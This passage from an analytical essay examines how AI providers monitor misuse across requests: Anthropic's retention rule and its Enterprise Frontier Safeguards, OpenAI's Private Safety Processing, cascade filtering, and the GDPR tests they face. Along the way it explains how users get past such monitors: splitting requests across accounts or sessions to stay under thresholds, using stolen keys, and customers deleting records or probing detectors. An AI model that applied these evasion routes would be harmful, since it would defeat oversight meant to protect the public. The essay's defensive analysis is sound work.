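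The choice depends mostly on how much harm a single success does. For spam or romance scams, the hundredth message does about as much damage as the first, so closing the account on the first night prevents nearly all the damage. For a biological weapon, one complete answer may be all the user needs, and even a perfect review the next morning comes too late. Anthropic therefore accepts false alarms in biology that would be unreasonable in other areas. Constantin (2026) notes in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that even after the cut in August, Fable 5 still barred work in virology and toxicology that could be used for good or harm. A reviewer who looked at a virologist's account would probably take no action, but a filter must block or allow an answer before it appears.

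Investigations can take far longer than a night. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including a network of fake dating apps and systems for monitoring dissidents. Investigators look for signs such as unusual spikes in an account's activity and compare them with outside information, for example from hacker forums. Only one of the cases, an attempt to copy a model's abilities by training on its outputs, involved Fable or the related Mythos models. Fable's strict live filters may be part of the reason, but Fable came out only in June, so criminals also had much less time to use it.

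### Cheap checks first

Companies can't review every message at length, so most sort the traffic first. An example from outside generative AI is SafeChat, which the delivery company DoorDash uses to moderate chat between customers and delivery workers. *SafeChat* (Pereira, 2026) describes how the company replaced a costly pipeline that used large language models for everything. Fast internal models now settle the obvious cases, and a language model scores the rest on several scales. The system handles millions of messages a day, and DoorDash credits it with fewer safety incidents and shorter delays.

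Most messages about a delivery are things like "leave it at the door", which is why this saves so much. If the first check costs c₁ per message, the second costs c₂, and the first passes on a share f of the traffic, the average cost is

c₁ + f · c₂.

If the first check costs c₁ per message and the language model costs 100 times as much, passing on only the ambiguous 5% of messages costs an average of 6c₁ per message, compared with 100c₁ for sending everything to the language model. If half the messages were ambiguous, the average would rise to 51c₁, making the arrangement much less attractive.

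This saving lowers detection because the language model never checks harmful messages that the first model wrongly clears. If the first model passes on 95% of harmful messages and the language model recognises 90% of those, together they detect 85.5%. A fast check on single messages would also clear a message that is harmful only because of an earlier one. An operator could lower the first model's threshold for accounts with recent violations, so that the language model checks more of their messages. Nothing would change for most users, and a past false flag would lead to closer checking instead of a block.

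SafeChat also lets staff change its rules without programming and test a new rule on past messages before it goes live, which is called backtesting. If a rule would have flagged 40,000 harmless messages last week, staff can catch the problem before it affects customers. Backtesting shows what a rule would have flagged but not how people would have reacted to it, so it predicts false alarms better than it predicts how well the rule will work against people who try to evade it.

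### An account isn't a person

In all these systems, companies count violations by account or organisation because that is what they can see. They want to know about people, or groups of people with a common plan, who often don't match the accounts or organisations being counted.

People share accounts. If five members of a family use one login and each gets one false flag in a month, the record looks like one person with five. Innocent questions from different members, such as one's about medicines and another's about a grandmother's daily routine, can also look worse together. A provider could limit the confusion by counting only flags from the same session or on the same subject, but it would then miss a patient user who splits a harmful request across sessions and subjects.

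People also change accounts. Strikes work on YouTube partly because creators don't want to lose a channel with a million subscribers. A new chatbot account has nothing in it, so a user who is banned from one only has to sign up again. Someone can also open several accounts from the start. If ten high-risk flags in a day trigger a review, five accounts with nine flags each produce 45 flags and no review. Anthropic tries to block fraudulent account creation, and providers can look for signs that accounts belong to the same person, such as a shared payment card or device. These links can be wrong, however. A whole university may appear to use one internet address, and a provider that treated it as one user would punish thousands of students for one person's requests.

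Credential theft creates the most serious mismatch between an account and the person using it. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) reports that some recent misuse involved business customers' stolen or misappropriated credentials, which is hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. A strike system treats a thief using a good customer's key as that customer. If the operator weighs violations as a proportion of all activity, the customer's long clean record also makes the thief less likely to be penalised.

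When an account's key may have been stolen, the useful history is a record of the account's normal activity. If a law firm that summarises contracts during office hours starts scanning networks at 3 a.m., the change is more informative than any one request. The firm might have hired a security team, so the sensible first step is to contact the customer, or to replace the key if the danger is immediate. Suspending the whole account would stop a thief, but it would also lock out the lawyers, who may be the only people who can tell the provider what happened.

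## What does keeping the history cost in privacy?

A record of an account's normal activity can reveal that someone has stolen the account, but a law firm's record may include everything its staff asked about their clients for a month. Transcript moderation avoids this problem because the moderator discards the conversation after each request. The privacy problem arises when a provider wants to connect separate requests, because someone must then store information between them. In 2026, AI companies and their business customers argued about what to store, where to store it, and who may read it.

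The argument barely involved individuals, because ZDR is an arrangement for businesses. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* says that OpenAI's version doesn't cover ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Go or Pro plans. Anthropic was also already keeping conversations from its consumer plans. The designer of the war film poster would benefit from ZDR only through an employer, such as a film studio that bought it to keep an unreleased plot secret.

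### How thirty days became the rule

On June 9, 2026, the day it released Claude Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all prompts and responses from its most capable models for 30 days, even for customers with zero data retention (ZDR). *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* explains that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests, such as repeated attempts with small variations, state-sponsored espionage and data extortion. Customers could turn retention on for one workspace and keep ZDR in the others, so a bank could use Fable 5 for its advertising and an older model for client files.

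Anthropic also limited who could read the stored data. Under the June version of the policy, a small group of approved reviewers could open a conversation only if it was flagged for potential serious harm or the customer asked in writing. Their software prevented copying, and a log they couldn't alter recorded each access. The current version, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, is looser. It lists a flag for potential harm, rather than potential serious harm, as an example of what permits a review. It also allows a flag to extend storage beyond 30 days, while the June version required a safety investigation or a legal duty.

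According to Axios, Anthropic's August risk report predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt the business, but called it "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". ai.rud.is (2026), a commentary on the report, points to a more concrete reason for the rule: Anthropic had seen attackers use a customer's stolen account or key against that customer's own systems, and had caught several of them only by looking across requests. This is good evidence that stored history sometimes helps, but "several" is too vague to show how many attacks a stateless check would have missed.

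OpenAI agreed about the danger but proposed a different remedy. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 19, 2026), it acknowledged that its existing checks for zero data retention (ZDR) customers evaluated each interaction individually. It previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), which looks for patterns across related interactions without letting OpenAI's staff read them. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and then, in another, about remote access or what security tools can detect.

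On September 1, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which also moves the stored data out of the provider's possession. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with ordinary ZDR. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* calls this a retreat after pushback in its headline, which is only partly right, because Anthropic's *API and data retention* still lists 30-day retention as the rule for these models unless a customer uses EFS or has special permission.

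The temporary exemption is awkward for Anthropic's argument, though. Anthropic called retention essential in August, then exempted some of its largest customers in September, before the replacement existed. Perhaps it considered them unlikely to misuse the models. That is reasonable for a big bank, but someone else could steal the bank's keys and misuse the models with them.

### What happens to a request under each system

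Suppose an analyst at a bank asks a model to summarise a loan file. With PSP and ZDR, automated classifiers still check the request. According to Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a consultancy's reading of OpenAI's implementation guide, the system saves the exchange if a classifier refers it for further checks or a sampling rule selects it. The system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the bank's own storage on Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud. The record expires after 30 days, and the bank must not delete it sooner. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the record but no copy.

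Automated systems can then examine related records together. If they find a worrying pattern, the bank gets the full alert, while OpenAI gets only its category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to restrict the bank's access. The bank can investigate with its own records and choose what to show OpenAI if it wants to appeal. The rollout to API customers began on September 22.

EFS entered public beta in November. The stored prompts and responses, which Anthropic calls Sealed Safety Data, go to the bank's own cloud account. Automated systems examine a rolling window of traffic for signs of stolen credentials or serious misuse, such as work on cyberattacks or biological weapons. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) says that a suspicious pattern produces a "Safety Case", a report that contains no prompts or responses. The bank's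 security team collects the report and investigates. If the bank gets Claude through Amazon Bedrock or a Google-managed service, the cloud provider runs the checks instead of Anthropic.

| | PSP with ZDR | EFS |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the content | Storage that the customer controls | The customer's cloud account |
| Encryption keys | With customer-managed keys on, OpenAI's key alone can't open a record | The customer can use its own keys |
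| What automated systems read | Exchanges that a classifier or sampling rule selected | A rolling window of traffic |
| Who receives an alert | The customer in full, OpenAI as a category and severity | The customer |
| Who can act on it | OpenAI can restrict access, and the customer can appeal | The customer decides what to do about a flag |
| Who pays | The customer presumably pays for its storage | Anthropic adds no charge, but the cloud provider bills the customer for storage and data transfer |

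In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia said that OpenAI's plan and Anthropic's original rule differed over evidence. He said Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted the customer to keep the case and the provider to keep the alert. Anthropic went further than OpenAI in one respect with EFS, which it describes as having the customer follow up the flags.

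OpenAI's choice to store only a selection of exchanges is better for privacy, but it could weaken detection. In a fragmented attack, each piece looks harmless, so the classifier may refer none of them and the system depends on the sample. Suppose it samples 10% of exchanges (an invented rate) and an attack has seven pieces, the median in Pramod and colleagues' benchmark. The chance that the store contains at least two of them is

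1 − 0.9⁷ − 7 · 0.1 · 0.9⁶ ≈ 15%.

So 85% of such attacks would leave no pair of records to connect. OpenAI could lower that share by having the classifier also refer mildly suspicious exchanges, but it would then store more innocent ones.

Customers who use EFS lose some features. Anthropic's batch service, which processes large jobs more slowly, doesn't accept new work under EFS, and its hosted agents don't run. Customers who manage their own encryption keys also can't use structured outputs (responses that fit a fixed format) with the Mythos-class models. A bank that processes a million loan files overnight might care more about losing these features than about the storage bill.

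### When the customer is the abuser

Sending alerts to the customer works well if the customer is the victim. A bank whose key has been stolen wants to know immediately, and its security team can tell better than Anthropic whether unusual activity is legitimate. But a company set up to run scams could ignore the alerts, or use them to learn which behaviour sets off the detector.

On paper, OpenAI's system handles this better, because OpenAI also gets a signal and can suspend the customer without reading anything. But an alert's category and severity don't show whether it is correct. If only 8% of flags are right, as in the earlier example of a million sessions, suspending every flagged customer would be unreasonable. OpenAI could wait for several severe alerts, ask the customer for an explanation, or both. A dishonest customer could then send only its innocent conversations. OpenAI's index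 might help, since it should at least show that other records exist.

Anthropic doesn't explain in its announcement what happens when a customer ignores its flags, but its live classifiers still block some requests, and it can suspend any customer under its usage policy. According to an Anthropic help page on ZDR, it also keeps the results of its safety classifiers under these arrangements to enforce that policy. A customer that accumulates hundreds of serious flags can therefore lose access even though nobody at Anthropic has read any of the conversations. Both companies also restrict these arrangements to eligible organisations, so they can turn away a company with no history and no plausible business.

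A dishonest customer who controls the storage could also delete the records or withdraw the key that makes them readable. So could a thief who stole the customer's cloud password along with its AI key. OpenAI's rule against early deletion covers honest customers who set the wrong expiry date. To guard against dishonest customers and thieves, the provider would need to notice missing records and treat the gap as suspicious, or stop serving the customer until the records are readable again.

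Both companies' announcements mention misuse spread over several accounts as a reason to monitor history, but neither explains how the checks would work across customers. If an attacker opens accounts at five different businesses, each business stores only part of the evidence and may not read what the others store. An automated system could compare all five histories if it had permission to read them. Otherwise it could compare only the alerts, and there might not be any, because the attacker split the work to keep each part below the alert threshold.

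### What outsiders can check

*OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, in The Next Web, noted that PSP's technical details weren't public at the time of the preview. OpenAI promised a white paper for September, and its documentation now refers customers to one. A white paper can explain the design, but someone still has to check that the running software follows it. Gogia considers that check the hard part, since security companies have worked with derived signals instead of raw content for a generation.

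Customers can check some of the provider's data handling themselves. A bank can see what arrives in its storage and when it expires. If it manages the encryption key through a cloud service that logs each use, it can also count how often the provider's software decrypts stored data. If a hundred exchanges went into storage last month and the log shows a million decryptions, the bank has reason to ask the provider why. The log can't show what the software did with the text after decrypting it.

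In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, proposes stronger guarantees using confidential computing and remote attestation. Confidential computing runs a program in a part of the processor's memory that even the machine's administrator can't read. With remote attestation, the processor computes a hash of the program it loaded and signs the hash with a key built into the chip. The customer's key service releases the decryption key only if the hash matches that of an approved version.

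This proves which program received the data, but someone still has to read the program to confirm that it outputs only a category and a severity. Every update changes the hash, so someone has to approve the new version, perhaps in a hurry if it fixes a security flaw. Tetali lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the open problems.

Outsiders know even less about how well the systems detect misuse. Neither announcement includes a detection rate or a false-positive rate, so a customer can't compare the benefit with the privacy it gives up. A consenting company could measure this fairly easily by staging the same multi-session attack many times, with PSP or EFS on in half the trials and ordinary ZDR in the rest, and counting the alerts. It would also need a month of harmless traffic to count false alarms.

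### When zero isn't zero

CX Today advises buyers to ask whether "zero retention" covers logs, metadata and safety signals as well as prompts and responses, and the documentation of both companies supports that advice. Under zero data retention (ZDR), Anthropic may still keep content where the law requires it or where its automated systems have flagged it, and it may keep a flagged session for up to two years. Anthropic lists this exception under the heading "Retention regardless of arrangement". This is hard to reconcile with Pogorelec's report that Anthropic keeps no copy once the data is in the customer's storage under EFS, so a customer's contract should state whether the exception applies there.

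OpenAI's data controls have similar exceptions. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and ZDR removes customer content from them. But OpenAI can, with written notice, make particular models ineligible for ZDR for particular customers. One alternative is Private Retention with PSP, in which OpenAI stores the content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure and excludes it from human review unless the law requires it. The other is Safety Retention, in which OpenAI may keep content that its classifiers flag, and people may read it, to investigate or prevent severe risks. Each company can therefore insist on retention when it is worried enough, so their positions were closer than the August headlines suggested.

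ZDR has a separate exception for images. OpenAI scans uploaded images for child sexual abuse material and, if its classifier flags one, keeps it for manual review. US law requires providers to report apparent abuse material, so no supplier can promise not to. As explained earlier, OpenAI estimates that at least about half of the images its older tool flagged weren't abuse. If the API's scanner has a similar error rate, reviewers will see some innocent photographs taken by parents and doctors.

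OpenAI offers fewer retention options for other images than for text. Its image-edit service is eligible for ZDR but not for Private Retention with PSP or for Safety Retention. A film studio can edit its poster without OpenAI keeping the versions, but OpenAI then has no stored chain of edits to examine, and the encrypted middle option isn't available. The studio would have to keep the edit log itself, which isn't a bad outcome because the studio knows which faces belong to actors who signed a release.

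### Four tests in European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to stored conversations that contain information about identifiable people, as business conversations usually do. For example, a loan file includes the borrower's name, and the name of the analyst who asked about it is in the log.

Responsibility under data protection law depends first on whether a company is a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, or a processor, which handles it on a controller's behalf. Anthropic describes itself as the processor for its API, which makes the customer the controller. But a processor that decides to use the data for a new purpose becomes a controller for that use. Anthropic chose to keep the data for a safety purpose that it defined, so a regulator could well treat it as a controller for the 30-day store. Anthropic would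 then need its own legal basis, most likely a legitimate interest, which requires that the storage be necessary and that people's rights not outweigh that interest. Detecting stolen keys is an easy interest to defend. Storing health information or political opinions needs a further justification, and people often enter both into chatbots.

**Purpose limitation** means that a company must specify its purposes when it collects data and may not later use the data for an incompatible one. A provider that tells customers in advance about misuse detection has partly met this requirement. Training a model on the same logs would be a separate purpose, and Anthropic promises not to do that without permission. Storing the logs with the customer adds a risk that gets less attention. An employer that can open logs kept for catching cyberattacks could also use them to find out which employees ask the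 most basic questions or are drafting a résumé.

Data minimisation limits data to what is necessary for the purpose. A regulator could ask Anthropic why it needs every prompt for 30 days when OpenAI's system works with only flagged exchanges and a sample. Anthropic could reply that a sample misses fragmented attacks. The rule also requires data to be adequate, which sometimes supports keeping more of it. Reading earlier messages more than halved false positives in Qiu and Li's test, so deleting the surrounding conversation could cause more innocent people to be accused.

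Storage limitation means keeping data in identifiable form no longer than necessary, but the law doesn't set a number of days. Anthropic explains in its help pages why it stores data, but not why 30 days is better than seven or 90. It could test this by replaying the attacks it has caught and counting how many it would have missed with a shorter window. If a seven-day window would have caught nearly all of them, keeping data for 30 days is hard to justify.

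The two-year limit for flagged content needs even more justification. Suppose a customer has 10,000 conversations a day, of which one in a thousand is harmful. A detector that catches 78% of the harmful ones with a 1% false-positive rate, as self-assessment does on Fable 5, would flag about 108 conversations a day. If the provider kept them all for two years, the archive would grow to about 79,000 conversations, nearly all of them harmless. Anthropic describes longer storage as rare, so its actual archive should be much smaller. If reviewers checked the flagged conversations, the provider could delete each one as soon as it was cleared, which would remove most of the problem.

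Privacy and fairness conflict most over automated decisions. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include decisions necessary for a contract, but the company must then usually let the person contest the result and have a human intervene. Blocking one edit to a poster probably isn't significant enough, but closing the account of a freelance designer who depends on it might be. Only individuals have this right, so a bank can't invoke it, but an employee who loses a job over an alert could.

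Passing the decision to somebody else doesn't necessarily avoid the rule. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives the score relies heavily on it. By analogy, a severity score could count as an automated decision if customers routinely suspend users based on it.

PSP prevents OpenAI's staff from reading the content, so an employee who reviews a suspension sees only a label and a number, which is hardly a meaningful human review. OpenAI addresses this by letting the customer share the relevant content when it appeals. This protects privacy and fairness fairly well when the customer is the one appealing. But an end user who believes the alert was wrong has to persuade the customer to share the evidence, and the customer may prefer to stop serving the user.

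### The case against keeping anything

The simplest objection to keeping the history is that stored conversations can leak. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could access a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, with chat histories among its more than one million log entries. Encryption and better passwords make such leaks less likely, and a shorter retention period reduces the number of conversations exposed if one happens. A customer with 10,000 conversations a day has 300,000 in storage under a 30-day rule and 70,000 under a seven-day rule.

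A shorter window also helps patient attackers. If someone sends ten related requests, one a week, at most five of them fall within any 30-day window, and at most one or two within any seven-day window. Espionage can last for months, so even 30 days is a compromise.

Courts can demand stored data and can also stop a company from deleting it. In May 2025, a US judge in *The New York Times*'s copyright lawsuit ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had deleted themselves. The duty to preserve new conversations lasted until late September. The order didn't affect API customers with ZDR, because OpenAI had no content of theirs to preserve. A court order can therefore override a promise to delete data after 30 days, and Anthropic's policy makes an exception for legal duties. If the records are kept in the customer's storage instead,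 the customer receives the demand. A bank in a dispute with a borrower might have to search a month of AI conversations that its provider would never have kept under ordinary ZDR.

People may also ask fewer questions if they think someone is watching. Jon Penney found in 2016 that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics fell after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US surveillance. Government surveillance is more frightening than a software company's log, so the effect of a 30-day rule is probably smaller. But it could still deter useful questions, such as whether something an employee's company does is illegal. That employee might worry more about a log in the employer's storage than about one at Anthropic.

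Some customers can't accept any storage by a provider. The companies that Anthropic consulted mentioned privileged legal material, non-public financial information and drug-safety reports, which only certain people may see. The banks among them wanted to know "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look", according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Storage under their own keys solves this for them, since they already have secure systems and cleared staff.

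EFS suits smaller customers less well. Anthropic designed it with more than 100 organisations, including a quarter of the Fortune 100. A law firm with six employees may have no security team to read a Safety Case, and its cloud storage may be easier to break into than Anthropic's. Gogia thinks ZDR shifts the burden of investigation instead of removing it. A small firm might be safer with the provider's 30-day store and trained reviewers, if it trusts the provider.

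Another way to address the objections is to keep scores and discard the text. The running score described earlier is one number per session, and a count of refusals isn't much bigger. If such a record leaks, it doesn't reveal the details of a loan. But a leaked label such as "child abuse, high severity" beside someone's name could do more damage than most leaked conversations, and without the text that person can't prove it wrong. A better detector also couldn't rescore old sessions without the original text.

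Storing vectors instead of messages is a poor way to hide the text. Morris and colleagues showed in 2023 that software could recover the exact text of passages about 25 words long from their embeddings in 92% of cases. A system like DeepContext mixes many messages into one state, which should make recovery harder, but an operator would have to test that before treating the state as anonymous.

Access logs are a cheaper protection and worth having under any of these arrangements. A reviewer who knows that each access leaves a permanent record is less likely to look up a former partner or a famous customer. The log works only if somebody reads it. Anthropic helps with this by offering eligible organisations audit logs of access to their data, since the customer has the strongest reason to check. The log also covers only people who use the official route. An intruder who copies the storage directly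 may leave no trace in it, so the encryption keys need to be kept apart from the stored data.
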